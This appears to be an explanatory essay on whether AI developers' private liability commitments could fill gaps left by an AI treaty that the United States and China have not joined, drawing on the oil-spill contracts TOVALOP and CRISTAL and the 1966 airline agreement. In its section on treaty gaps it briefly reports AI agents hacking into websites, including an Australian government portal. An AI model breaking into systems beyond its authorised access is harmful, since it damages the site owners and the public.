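# Can private commitments by AI developers stand in for a treaty that key states have not joined?

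## What gap does a treaty leave when key states stay out?

A treaty is a written agreement, usually between states, that is binding under international law on those who join it. States use treaties to address harm that crosses borders, such as oil spills, air accidents and nuclear accidents, and some governments now want one for artificial intelligence (AI). Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are headquartered in the United States or China. If neither country joined an AI treaty, the governments with the most control over those companies would have no duties under it.

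AI developers could try to fill the gap with their own commitments. Whether that could work depends first on what is missing when a state stays out.

### Why a treaty stops at its members

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party state, meaning one that has not joined it, without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Otherwise, it may carry on as before, however many others have joined. The main exception is custom. If enough states follow a rule because they believe the law requires it, the rule can come to bind states that never joined the treaty. That usually takes years of practice, and there is no such record for AI. Custom is also a poor source for details such as the amount of insurance a company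 must hold.

A state joins a treaty by ratifying it, not just by signing it, and ratification normally requires approval at home first. Signing alone creates only a light duty. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, cites Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, under which a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while ratification is pending. This duty does not oblige the signatory to pass any law, and it ends once the state makes clear that it will not join.

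Treaty duties fall on states, and a company normally has to meet them only when a state turns them into national law or a constitution lets national courts apply the treaty directly. The European Union (EU) took the usual route, legislation, with the first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. When the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act, its 2024 regulation. The declaration appears in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. A company that ignored those principles in the EU would therefore be breaking the AI Act rather than the convention.

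The EU's declaration also shows that a company can still be subject to foreign law when its home state stays out of the treaty. The declaration covers private actors that place AI systems on the EU market or use them there, with no exception for foreign ones. An American developer that sells in Europe must follow European law there, whatever treaties the United States ratifies. But without an agreement between the two sides, the EU cannot oblige an American court to help a European victim collect money in the United States.

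### What a liability treaty supplies

A liability treaty is a treaty about who pays for harm. The Paris Convention of 1960, which covers nuclear accidents and has mostly western European members, is a useful model because it contains all the usual parts:

- It names who pays. Victims claim against the operator of the nuclear installation and do not have to work out which supplier made the faulty component. Lawyers call this channelling.
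- It settles whether fault matters. The operator has strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused whether or not the operator was at fault.
- It provides for a liability limit, the most that the responsible party must pay for one incident. Since amendments took effect in 2022, member states must set this at €700 million or more.
- It makes insurance or other financial security compulsory, so that there is money to pay claims.
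- It gives one country's courts jurisdiction, normally those of the member state where the accident happened.
- It obliges the other member states to recognise and enforce the judgment, without hearing the case again.

Strict liability, liability caps, insurance and the enforcement of judgments depend on one another. A cap on liability makes insurers more willing to cover the risk and an industry more willing to accept strict liability. A judgment is worth little if the company keeps its assets in a country whose courts don't have to enforce it.

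People harmed by AI across a border have no equivalent. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains why national law serves them badly. It is hard to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system, or which company in a long supply chain was responsible. If the parties are in different countries, a court must also decide whether it can hear the case and whose law applies. In one of Tran's examples, an Australian mayor considered suing the American company OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not proceed, so no court answered those questions. The EU has not settled AI liability among its own members either. It revised its general rules on defective products but never adopted its Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive.

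Tran suggests that AI governance could borrow strict liability, channelling and pooled compensation funds from nuclear and other regimes, but does not propose a design, because the political obstacles to a binding regime are so large. A practical obstacle is that harm from AI may involve a model's developer, the business that built a product on it and the product's user, whereas a nuclear accident has a known site and operator. Tran notes that private insurance works best where victims and losses are easy to identify, and that large insurers are already piloting policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. The nuclear model would suit harms of that kind better than slow, diffuse ones, such as damage to a country's information environment.

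The Council of Europe convention, a human rights treaty, would not supply the missing parts even if every state joined. Article 9 requires each party to have measures that ensure accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts, but leaves the content of those measures to national law. The convention sets no liability limit and no insurance requirement. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about what the convention means must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice.

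### Four gaps, with an example of each

The absence of the United States and China, which people often describe as the problem, is only one of the ways a treaty can fail to protect a victim.

An AI developer's home state may be outside the treaty. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* mentions a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, tools that carry out tasks online, hacked into websites including an Australian government portal. Suppose Australia belonged to an AI liability treaty and the United States did not. An Australian court could order OpenAI to pay, and Australia could seize the company's assets there. To collect the rest, Australia would have to go to an American court. That court might recognise the judgment under its own rules, but no treaty would require it to.

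A liability treaty may not cover victims whose own state has not joined. Tran describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. Suppose the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, and the United States has joined the treaty but the patient's country has not. The patient might be excluded, as the original Paris Convention on nuclear liability excluded damage suffered in non-party states unless the operator's own state had legislated otherwise. The patient could still claim against the local firm, but it may have far less money than the model's developer.

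A treaty may not yet be in force because too few signatories have ratified it. Norway signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened for signature, but the convention was still not in force in September 2026. If a Norwegian public authority's AI system had wrongly refused someone a benefit that month, that person could have relied on Norwegian law but not on the convention. This gap may close with time, but usually not for people already harmed, because treaties do not normally apply to events before they take effect.

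Finally, the treaty may exempt private firms, or let states do so. Suppose a state has ratified the Council of Europe convention but chosen not to apply its detailed duties to companies, and a recruitment company's AI system there rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin. Even though every relevant state has joined the treaty, the applicants have only the protection that national law gives them.

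A treaty can leave several gaps at once. In the case of the Australian portal, Australia had helped draft the Council of Europe convention but had not signed it, the United States had signed but not ratified it, and the convention was not in force for anyone.

### Where AI treaties stand in late 2026

The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 European states separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Verdragenbank lists 20 signatories: 14 of the organisation's member states, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. As of September 2026, only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio.

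Under Article 30, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts toward the five, but the EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If all four ratified in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

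Portfolio, drawing on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two reasons for the delay. The first is that parliaments and ministries take time. The second is that entry into force would start the work of a Conference of the Parties, a forum of member governments that would monitor and interpret the convention. Governments that see AI as a matter of industrial policy and security may not want such a forum to narrow their choices while competitors remain free. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far mainly signals support.

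China could not have signed the convention in 2026 even if it had wanted to. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and non-member states that took part in the drafting may sign, and the Council of Europe does not list China among the participants. Under Article 31, other states can join once the convention is in force, but only if every existing party agrees to invite them.

The convention's duties apply automatically to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, Article 3 lets each state choose between applying the convention's main chapters to them and taking "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway have chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, but a state can change its choice at any time. Javadi reports in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* that the United States and its non-European allies pressed for the second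 option, and that the EU gave way because the Americans might otherwise have left the talks. Stoyanova also traces the treatment of private actors to the setting of the negotiations in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. "Exemption" is a little too strong, since Article 3 obliges every party to address the risks that private companies create. But each government decides what is enough, and for many frontier developers that would be the US government. The convention also excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It excludes research on systems not yet available for use as well, unless testing could interfere with human rights,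 democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion could matter a good deal for companies that test their most capable models internally for months.

The United States signed the convention under President Biden, but his successor, Donald Trump, has taken a very different position. On 19 November 2026, he spoke at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. According to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his term for AI). He also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need careful management.

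Trump accepts some international texts on the subject. Four days earlier, the United States and nine partner countries had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He objects to rules that might slow American developers down, and a liability treaty could easily look like one.

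China's President, Xi Jinping, uses very different language. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Daily Sabah reports that he has also called for more laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. These general calls for cooperation do not commit China to paying foreign victims or to letting a foreign court judge a Chinese company.

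The United States and China have clearly agreed on little. In September, after a summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Daily Sabah expected Trump and Xi to work out the details when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi urged coordination on AI safety at the meeting. It is not clear from the first reports whether they settled anything. A working channel could help one government warn the other that an AI agent was out of control, but it would not determine who pays for the damage.

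Other governments and parliaments want more. Canada's Prime Minister, Mark Carney, said at APEC that it was "past time" for international frameworks. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reported that a week earlier the European Parliament had voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that included a call for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. In 2024, Javadi thought it plausible that the United Nations would adopt an ambitious AI treaty and that the United States, China and many European states would decline to join. Javadi still preferred this to a weak treaty, because the members could work to bring others in later. No such treaty exists, so the forecast is untested, but the part about the United States looks sound for as long as Trump's position holds.

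### What companies can promise instead

A company can make a promise whether or not its government has ratified a treaty. The promise can take three main forms, which differ in who can hold the company to it.

A unilateral policy is a promise that one company publishes about its own conduct and can normally change by itself. A joint declaration is a statement of shared intentions that several companies sign, often with governments, and it creates no contract. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026, is an example. A binding private agreement is a contract among companies. If one of them breaks it, another can go to court or to arbitration, where private judges accepted by the parties give a binding decision. Starting in 1969, tanker owners used such a contract for oil spills.

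A binding private agreement could in principle cover all four gaps, because the company's consent takes the place of the state's. Developers could promise to pay victims in any country, from the day they signed, and for harm that a treaty leaves out. But a contract, like a treaty under Article 34, places duties only on those who agree to it. A holdout, meaning a company that stays out of an agreement its competitors have joined, owes nothing under it. The problem then becomes missing companies instead of missing states, which may be easier to solve because there are few frontier developers and none of them needs a vote in parliament to sign.

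What a company promises matters as much as the form of the promise. A compensation commitment is a promise to pay for harm after it happens, while a prevention commitment is a promise to prevent harm by taking or avoiding certain actions, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. A victim can see whether a company has paid, but outsiders may be unable to see whether it ran the tests properly. If it did not, money may come too late to help.

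The two kinds of commitment also stand in for different treaties. Nuclear non-proliferation, the European Parliament's model, aims to prevent harm by restricting who may have nuclear weapons and using inspectors to check. The Paris Convention deals with compensation, so AI developers could copy all of its terms into a contract without promising anything about which models they will build.

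## How did tanker owners and oil companies pay for spills where no treaty applied?

From 1969 to 1997, most of the world's tanker owners promised to pay for oil spills under a contract called TOVALOP (the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability for Oil Pollution). It included spills in countries that had not joined the oil pollution treaties. From 1971, oil companies paid more under a second contract, CRISTAL, when the tanker owner's share ran out. Joining was voluntary, but both contracts were binding on those who joined.

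### The spill, the treaties and the contracts

On 18 March 1967, the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off south-west England and lost its entire cargo of crude oil. The oil reached the coasts of England, the Channel Islands and Brittany. The spill cost the British and French governments more than $16 million, according to *International Oil Pollution* (1983), a study by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. The ship's owners settled out of court for $7.2 million.

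The governments were in a weak legal position. At the time, anyone claiming for oil pollution generally had to prove that the shipowner had been negligent, according to *Our History* by the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation (ITOPF). Tanker owners founded ITOPF in 1968 to run TOVALOP.

Britain asked the United Nations' shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), to consider new rules. Two treaties followed:

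- The Civil Liability Convention of November 1969 gave the shipowner strict liability for pollution damage, up to a limit, and made insurance compulsory for ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo. It took effect in June 1975.
- The Fund Convention of December 1971 created an international fund to pay for damage above the shipowner's limit. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea contribute to it. It took effect in October 1978.

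*Civil Liability of the Shipowner for Oil Pollution Damages* (Serena, 1981) recounts that some delegations at the 1969 conference wanted to make shipowners liable for spills, while others wanted to make cargo owners liable. Canada proposed charging shipowners up to a set amount and cargo owners for anything above it. The conference made only shipowners liable, and the Fund Convention added payments from the cargo side two years later.

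Seven oil companies, which operated many tankers themselves, agreed the text of TOVALOP in January 1969. It took effect that October, a month before governments adopted the first convention. CRISTAL followed in January 1971, eleven months before the second. *Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability For Oil Pollution* (1969) lists Esso, Gulf, Mobil, Standard Oil of California and Texaco, all American companies, among the original signatories. The United States never ratified either convention, which its Senate would not accept, but its companies took on many of the same obligations by contract.

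Besides responding to the disaster, the companies hoped to deter governments from passing their own laws or, failing that, to "persuade them by example to legislate sensibly", according to an industry official quoted by GAO. In *Pollution at Sea*, one participant recalls two senior oil executives discussing over breakfast a voluntary scheme that would persuade countries with vulnerable coastlines, such as South Africa, not to legislate alone. He had the impression that such talks had begun before the Torrey Canyon sank. ITOPF's *Celebrating 50 years* (2018) instead traces the scheme to the spill. Both accounts can be true, since the spill made new laws much more likely. Without the threat of new laws, the companies would have had less reason to offer compensation that no court had ordered.

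### What tanker owners promised

A tanker owner joined TOVALOP by entering its ships. A bareboat charterer, a company that hires a ship without a crew and runs it as its own, could join the same way. The promise then applied to those ships in the waters of any country, unless an international convention already covered the damage there. It applied regardless of the ship's flag or the victim's nationality.

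Under TOVALOP, owners originally promised only to remove the oil or repay governments for reasonable clean-up costs, so a fisherman who lost a season's catch had no claim. In June 1978, the members rewrote TOVALOP to match the main provisions of the Civil Liability Convention. By 1983, according to GAO, it also covered damage, and individuals as well as governments could claim.

GAO describes the owner's liability as strict, with few defences. In 1983, the liability limit was $160 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's size) or $16.8 million, whichever was lower.

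Each member had to satisfy ITOPF that it could pay up to the limit. Most did so through a protection and indemnity (P&I) club, a mutual insurer that covers shipowners' liabilities to others. The insurer paid claims directly, so victims did not have to collect from the shipowner. But a victim who disagreed with the outcome could not enforce the agreement against the owner. GAO counted this among the scheme's main weaknesses.

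### What oil companies promised

CRISTAL originally stood for Contract Regarding an Interim Supplement to Tanker Liability for Oil Pollution. The last version, which ran from 1994 to 1997, no longer had "interim" in its title. Its full text survives as Cristal Limited's *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution*.

Any company that produced, refined, traded or stored oil could join the scheme, as could any company that received oil in bulk for its own use. Members contributed to a common fund in proportion to the oil they received. Cristal Limited, a Bermuda company, managed the fund and asked members for more money when it ran low. The fund held only $3 million to $5 million when GAO reported on it, so the scheme depended mainly on the members' duty to pay when asked.

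The contract offered compensation to any person who suffered pollution damage, including a state. Damage meant physical damage, proven economic loss resulting directly from the contamination, and the cost of reasonable work to restore natural resources. It excluded any other harm to the environment. To receive money, a claimant had to meet several conditions:

- A CRISTAL member had to own the spilled oil. The contract defined ownership broadly. For example, it included oil on its way to a member's terminal if the spill happened within 250 nautical miles.
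- The shipowner had to have paid its own share first.
- The claimant had to have taken all reasonable steps to recover the money from anyone else who was liable, though normally not from the shipowner.
- Cristal Limited had to receive written notice of the claim within two years of the incident.
- The cause could not be war, an exceptional natural event, sabotage by an outsider or a government's failure to maintain navigation lights. These closely matched the shipowner's defences under the Civil Liability Convention.

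Cristal Limited was the "sole judge" of whether a claim was valid. Under clause II, it owed duties only to the member companies, and they owed duties only to it and to one another. Victims were therefore not third-party beneficiaries, people whom the law lets enforce a promise made for their benefit in a contract they are not party to. Clause XI added that the contract created no trust, so outsiders could not claim under English law as beneficiaries of one. The same clause gave the English courts exclusive jurisdiction, and the contract did not provide for arbitration.

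If Cristal Limited rejected a fishing cooperative's claim, the cooperative could not appeal under the contract. A member company could perhaps have sued in London, but it would have been spending its own money to make the common fund pay out more.

Members could leave on six months' notice but still had to contribute to the cost of earlier incidents. They could also change the terms for future incidents with 75% of the votes cast, and victims and their governments had no vote.

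### How the contracts gave way to the treaties

TOVALOP did not apply where the Civil Liability Convention did. By 1977 the convention applied in 32 countries, according to *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977), a conference paper from ITOPF.

CRISTAL paid victims where the Fund Convention was not in force. Where both conventions were in force, it repaid its members what they had contributed to the international fund for that incident, and it paid victims who would otherwise have gone uncompensated. If the money could not cover all of these claims, Cristal Limited reduced them in proportion, so an oil company seeking a refund ranked equally with an uncompensated victim. In treaty countries, CRISTAL was partly a way for oil companies to share the cost of the treaty among themselves.

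When the Civil Liability Convention took effect in 1975, tanker owners had to decide whether to keep TOVALOP. According to Bessemer Clark's *The Future of TOVALOP*, most members of an ITOPF sub-committee wanted a new version that offered the convention's terms everywhere. The P&I clubs were unenthusiastic because they felt this would give a windfall to countries that had not bothered to join. Spill victims there would get the convention's rights, while their governments would avoid its burdens, such as issuing insurance certificates.

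The clubs also saw that a victim might refuse the offer and sue for more under national law. Under the convention, an owner limits its liability by setting up a fund with a court, and all claimants must then seek their money from that fund. A contract among tanker owners could not force outsiders to do this. The clubs eventually approved the new version, and Bessemer Clark thought it deserved "at least a qualified approval and a fair trial".

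### One spill, three outcomes

Suppose that in 1983 a tanker of 50,000 gross tons spilled oil off a country that had joined neither convention. Clean-up and damage came to $50 million. The tanker was in TOVALOP and the oil belonged to a CRISTAL member.

The shipowner's limit was $160 per ton, or $8 million for 50,000 tons. CRISTAL raised the total available from all sources to $36 million, adding $28 million. The remaining $14 million went unpaid unless the victims could recover it under national law.

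The table compares this case with one where the oil belonged to a company outside CRISTAL and one where both conventions applied. It uses the limits GAO gives for 1983.

| | Both contracts | TOVALOP only | Both conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipowner pays | $8 million | $8 million | $8.75 million |
| CRISTAL or the international fund pays | $28 million | Nothing | $41.25 million |
| Unpaid | $14 million | $42 million | Nothing |

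The shipowner pays nearly the same in each case. The difference comes from the second layer of compensation, which depended on whether the owner of the oil had joined CRISTAL, something victims could not control. Cristal Limited could raise its ceiling from $36 million to $72 million at its own discretion, and the higher ceiling would have covered this spill in full.

Both sets of members raised their limits in 1987. By 1994, CRISTAL stated its limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. For the same 50,000-ton tanker, the shipowner's side had to pay SDR 21.9 million before CRISTAL paid anything, and the total could reach SDR 61.3 million. That total was then worth more than $80 million, enough to cover the $50 million spill in full. For the largest tankers, the maximum was SDR 120 million.

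In 1983, neither the contracts nor the conventions could have covered the damage from a catastrophic spill. The supertanker Amoco Cadiz spilled 65 million gallons of oil off Brittany in 1978, leading to claims of about $2 billion. The conventions capped compensation at about $59 million.

### Why nearly every tanker joined

TOVALOP took full effect in October 1969, once its members owned 50% of the world's tanker tonnage. Six months later they owned 80%. By 1977, they owned 98% of the fleet outside the Eastern bloc, plus more than 4 million tons of Eastern bloc tankers.

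The founding companies operated a significant part of the world's tanker fleet, so the scheme was large from the start. They also chartered, or hired, tankers from independent owners, who risked losing that business if they stayed out. The P&I clubs recommended a standard charter clause in which the owner guaranteed that its tanker was in TOVALOP. Customers had a further reason to insist on this because, in 1983, CRISTAL covered a spill only if the tanker was in TOVALOP.

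Insurers made it easy to join TOVALOP. The clubs agreed to extend their normal cover to TOVALOP claims, and according to ITOPF, the agreement would never have succeeded without this. They also collected ITOPF's fee as part of the owner's premium. UK P&I Club's *TOVALOP* (1996), a circular to the club's members, mentions that some port authorities added pressure by asking to see a TOVALOP certificate before they let a tanker load or unload.

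It is hard to tell how much each of these mattered during TOVALOP's rapid growth in 1969 and 1970, because the evidence about ports and charter clauses comes from a circular written when the scheme was ending. But together they explain why TOVALOP had so few holdouts for so long, since even owners that cared nothing for coastal communities needed cargoes, insurance and access to ports.

CRISTAL never covered as much of its market. Its members accounted for about 92% of the crude and fuel oil shipped by sea in the early 1980s. By 1997 it covered 80% of cargoes, according to the insurance broker Sedgwick. The two figures may not measure the same thing. But GAO had already noticed pressure within the oil industry to shrink or abolish the fund, which cost members money whenever another member's oil caused a large enough spill.

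### What CRISTAL actually paid

CRISTAL paid out little in its first seven years. GAO counted 21 claims worldwide in that period. Cristal Limited settled nine for a total of $4.7 million and rejected three. The other nine were still open and were worth about $1 million at most.

ITOPF's 1977 paper presents the low figures as good news. It counts about 100 incidents in six years to which CRISTAL could have applied, concludes that victims in most of them received enough from other sources, and infers that oil spills cause relatively limited damage. This was the industry's own assessment, and CRISTAL's conditions would have kept some losses out of the count. Most of the claims that GAO describes came from shipowners or their agents seeking to recover cleanup costs. Covering those costs still helped coastal communities, because an owner that expects to be repaid has more reason to start cleaning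 up at once. But we can learn little from these claims about how the scheme treated a fisherman or a hotel owner with a disputed loss.

### The United States outside the treaties

The United States helped lead the negotiations for both conventions and signed them. When the first reached the Senate in 1970, the Foreign Relations Committee supported it but advised waiting for the second. Presidents Nixon and Ford then sent Congress bills to put the conventions into effect, but neither bill passed. Members of Congress objected mainly that the compensation limits were too low and that the conventions would override stronger state laws.

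This left American victims dependent on a mix of federal and state law. Federal law made a spiller strictly liable for clean-up costs, normally up to $150 per gross ton, but it covered private losses only in a few special cases. Otherwise, a fisherman had to rely on state law or prove in court that the spiller was at fault. Between 1971 and 1982, the federal government committed $124 million from its main pollution clean-up fund but recovered only $49 million from spillers.

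TOVALOP and CRISTAL provided some compensation where no treaty applied. GAO said they gave "significant protection" to victims as well as to the industry. But it found that, compared with the conventions, they had lower combined limits, allowed defences that were harder for a claimant to overcome, and paid nothing when nobody could identify the tanker responsible. They would also last only as long as the companies wanted to keep them.

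In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon spent about $2 billion on the clean-up alone (Archer, 1996, *Oil Tankers & Pollution Laws*). Even CRISTAL's highest compensation limit in the 1990s would have covered less than a tenth of that. Exxon was large enough to pay, but a smaller owner would probably have run out of money.

Congress had been trying to pass an oil spill law for about 15 years when public anger over the Alaska spill ended the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. For all but the smallest tankers, it raised the federal liability limit to $1,200 per gross ton or $10 million, whichever was greater. For the 50,000-ton tanker in the example above, that meant $60 million instead of $7.5 million. The limit did not apply if the spill resulted from gross negligence, an employee's misconduct or a breach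 of certain federal regulations. The Petroleum Industry Research Foundation, which studied the law for the US Department of Energy, argued that the regulations were so detailed that almost every spill would involve a breach.

The Act met both earlier objections to the conventions, since its limits were higher and it left states free to impose tougher rules. It dropped CRISTAL's central idea, that cargo owners should share the cost, and placed all federal liability on the tanker side. TOVALOP and CRISTAL had covered only payment after a spill, but the Act also required all tankers in US waters to have double hulls by 2015.

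This was the kind of unilateral law that the founders of TOVALOP had hoped to prevent. In response, Shell suspended its own shipments to most mainland US ports, and the Danish company Maersk withdrew its crude and heavy oil tankers, citing "unacceptable and unbearable risks". Other companies ordered double-hulled ships and bought more insurance. The contracts had not stopped American states from legislating either, and by 1990, 17 of the 24 coastal states already imposed unlimited liability on tanker owners.

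### Why both contracts ended on the same day

ITOPF's members voted on 6 November 1996 to end TOVALOP on 20 February 1997. CRISTAL's three-year term expired the same day, and its board had already decided not to renew it.

The main reason was that the treaties had improved. Governments had updated both conventions in 1992, and the new versions took effect in 1996. They raised the limits on shipowners' liability and added cover for spills from tankers travelling without cargo and for the cost of averting a serious threat when no oil escaped. More countries were also joining. By early 1997, 97 of IMO's 155 member states had adopted the Civil Liability Convention, according to *Hole appears in tanker spill cover* (Knott, 1997). An IMO official told Knott that the contracts had "outlived their usefulness".

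That still left 58 IMO members outside, including Angola, Argentina, Iran, Iraq and Libya. The United States was also outside, but had its own Act. Sedgwick warned that after a spill in a country without such protection, the owner and its insurers might now "walk away". The government could be left pursuing a company whose only asset was the wrecked ship. The Torrey Canyon's owner had been an offshore company registered in Bermuda (Rares 2017, *Ships that Changed the Law*).

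Sedgwick reported that many interested parties hoped the loss of TOVALOP and CRISTAL would push the remaining countries to ratify. In the 1970s the clubs had worried that free cover rewarded countries for staying out, and now the companies were withdrawing that cover. People in those countries would bear the losses from any delay, though they had no say in the vote.

### Private contracts inside the treaty system

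Shipowners soon made new contracts for a different purpose. In 2003, governments agreed to add a third layer of compensation, the Supplementary Fund, for countries that wanted more protection. It raised the maximum compensation for one incident to SDR 750 million, according to IOPC Funds' *Texts of the Conventions* (2018). Oil receivers would pay for the new layer, which would increase their share of the cost of spills relative to shipowners'.

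Shipowners responded with the Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (STOPIA), which took effect on 3 March 2005, the same day as the Supplementary Fund. Steamship Mutual, one of the P&I clubs, told its members that the agreement recognised the extra burden on oil receivers and showed shipowners' support for the treaty system. A revised version followed in 2006, together with the Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (TOPIA). According to Gard's *Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement 2006* (2005), the two agreements were meant to split total costs equally between shipowners and oil receivers over time.

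STOPIA applies to tankers of up to 29,548 gross tons, whose treaty limits are low. If a small tanker's limit is SDR 5 million and its spill causes SDR 15 million of damage, the shipowner pays the first 5 million and the main international fund pays the other 10 million. The shipowner then repays the fund that 10 million, because STOPIA makes shipowners responsible for costs up to SDR 20 million. Under TOPIA, which covers the largest spills, shipowners repay half of whatever the Supplementary Fund pays for damage caused by tankers, according to West P&I's summary.

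Victims still claim under the treaties, and Skuld's *STOPIA 2006* stresses that the contract leaves their rights against the international fund unchanged. If a shipowner broke its promise, the fund would be short of the money it was owed but would still have to pay the victims.

The clubs have also solved the problem of recruitment by automatically entering nearly all tankers within the size limit in STOPIA as a condition of their insurance. In *Circular 4/05* (2005), the UK P&I Club expected charterers to demand participation as well and supplied a clause for this, much as the clubs had done for TOVALOP.

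## What happened when airlines and offshore oil operators contracted around a treaty problem?

The tanker contracts paid for spills in countries that had not joined a treaty. Airlines faced a different problem in 1965, when the United States was about to leave a treaty on air accidents. Offshore oil operators in north-west Europe signed a contract in 1974, while governments were working towards a treaty that never took effect. In both industries, companies needed a government's permission to operate.

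### Why the United States threatened to leave

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 set out what an airline owed a passenger who was injured or killed on an international flight. Representatives of 32 countries agreed on it after about four years of talks, according to *The Time Has Come*, a history of the convention by a law firm. The United States sent only observers but joined in 1934.

The convention was a compromise between passengers and a young industry. A passenger did not have to prove that the airline was at fault, but under Article 20(1) the airline could avoid paying by proving that it and its staff had taken all necessary measures to prevent the damage. Article 22(1) limited the airline's liability to 125,000 gold francs per passenger, or about $8,300. The limit did not apply if the airline was guilty of wilful misconduct.

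In June 1962, an Air France charter flight crashed at Orly airport in Paris, killing all 122 passengers, who were members of the Atlanta Art Association. Families sued over 62 of the deaths. Air France argued that the convention limited each claim to $8,291.87, or about $514,000 for all 62. The Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, agreed in *Bates Block et al. v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1967) that the convention applied.

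Governments had doubled the limit in the Hague Protocol of 1955, as *Carriage by Air in the U.S. Court of Appeals* notes, but the United States had not ratified the protocol and thought even the new limit was too low. On 15 November 1965, the United States gave the six months' notice required to leave the Warsaw Convention. It offered to withdraw the notice if governments were likely to agree on a limit of around $100,000, or on rules with no limit, and if the main airlines accepted a limit of $75,000 in the meantime.

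Governments met in Montreal in February 1966 and failed to agree on a new limit. The airlines then accepted the $75,000 figure, largely through the efforts of their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA). The United States withdrew its notice just before it was due to take effect on 15 May, although governments had not met the first condition.

The airlines had good reason to accept the agreement, because if the United States had left the convention, American courts could have awarded damages with no treaty limit. McGilchrist, in *Notices in the Passenger Ticket*, describes the agreement as the US government's condition for staying in.

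### How a contract could change the treaty's limit

The 1966 Montreal Agreement relied on the last sentence of Article 22(1) of the Warsaw Convention, which allowed an airline and a passenger to agree on a higher liability limit by "special contract". Airlines could therefore raise the limit through their tickets without amending the Convention, and no state had to ratify the agreement. Article 23 made any term that set a lower limit void.

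The airlines made two changes to their contracts with passengers:

- They raised the limit to $75,000 per passenger, including legal costs. This was about nine times the Warsaw limit.
- They gave up the defence in Article 20(1). An airline could no longer avoid paying by proving that it had taken all necessary measures.

Together, the changes amounted to strict liability up to $75,000, though an airline could still argue that the passenger's own negligence had contributed to the injury.

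The agreement applied only to journeys that began, ended or had an agreed stop in the United States, the country that had made the threat. A connecting flight could count as part of such a journey, because the *Warsaw Convention* treated travel on several airlines as one trip if the parties had regarded it as a single operation. A passenger flying only from London to Cairo gained nothing, so the same airline could owe two passengers very different amounts for the same injury.

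### Who could enforce the airlines' promise

Passengers could enforce the higher limit themselves because it was a term of their own contract with the airline, so they did not have to rely on the law of third-party beneficiaries. This put them in a much stronger position than the victims of an oil spill, who had no contract with the tanker owner or the oil company. The arrangement did not cover people on the ground who were hurt by a falling aircraft.

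A US federal regulation, as republished on the website CustomsMobile, requires each participating airline to include the agreement's terms in its conditions of carriage and to notify passengers of them. According to the *Code of Federal Regulations*, participating airlines also waive the Article 20(1) defence. An airline can become a participant by signing the agreement, by filing a signed copy of it or "by operation of law". In the last case, an airline with US authority to operate is treated as having agreed even if it never filed the paperwork.

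Suppose a foreign airline began flying to New York without signing the agreement, and a passenger died in a crash. The airline could not rely on the $8,300 limit, because its permission to fly the route would already have committed it to $75,000. McGilchrist describes the airlines as accepting the terms "voluntarily", but also notes that those joining were the ones that wanted to keep flying to and from the United States.

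Some terms were harder to enforce. The agreement required airlines to print the notice about the liability limit in 10-point type, but Korean Air Lines used 8-point type. After a Soviet fighter shot down one of its aircraft in September 1983, relatives of the dead passengers argued that the airline should lose its limit because the type was too small. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1989 because neither the convention nor the 1966 agreement imposed that penalty for a defective notice.

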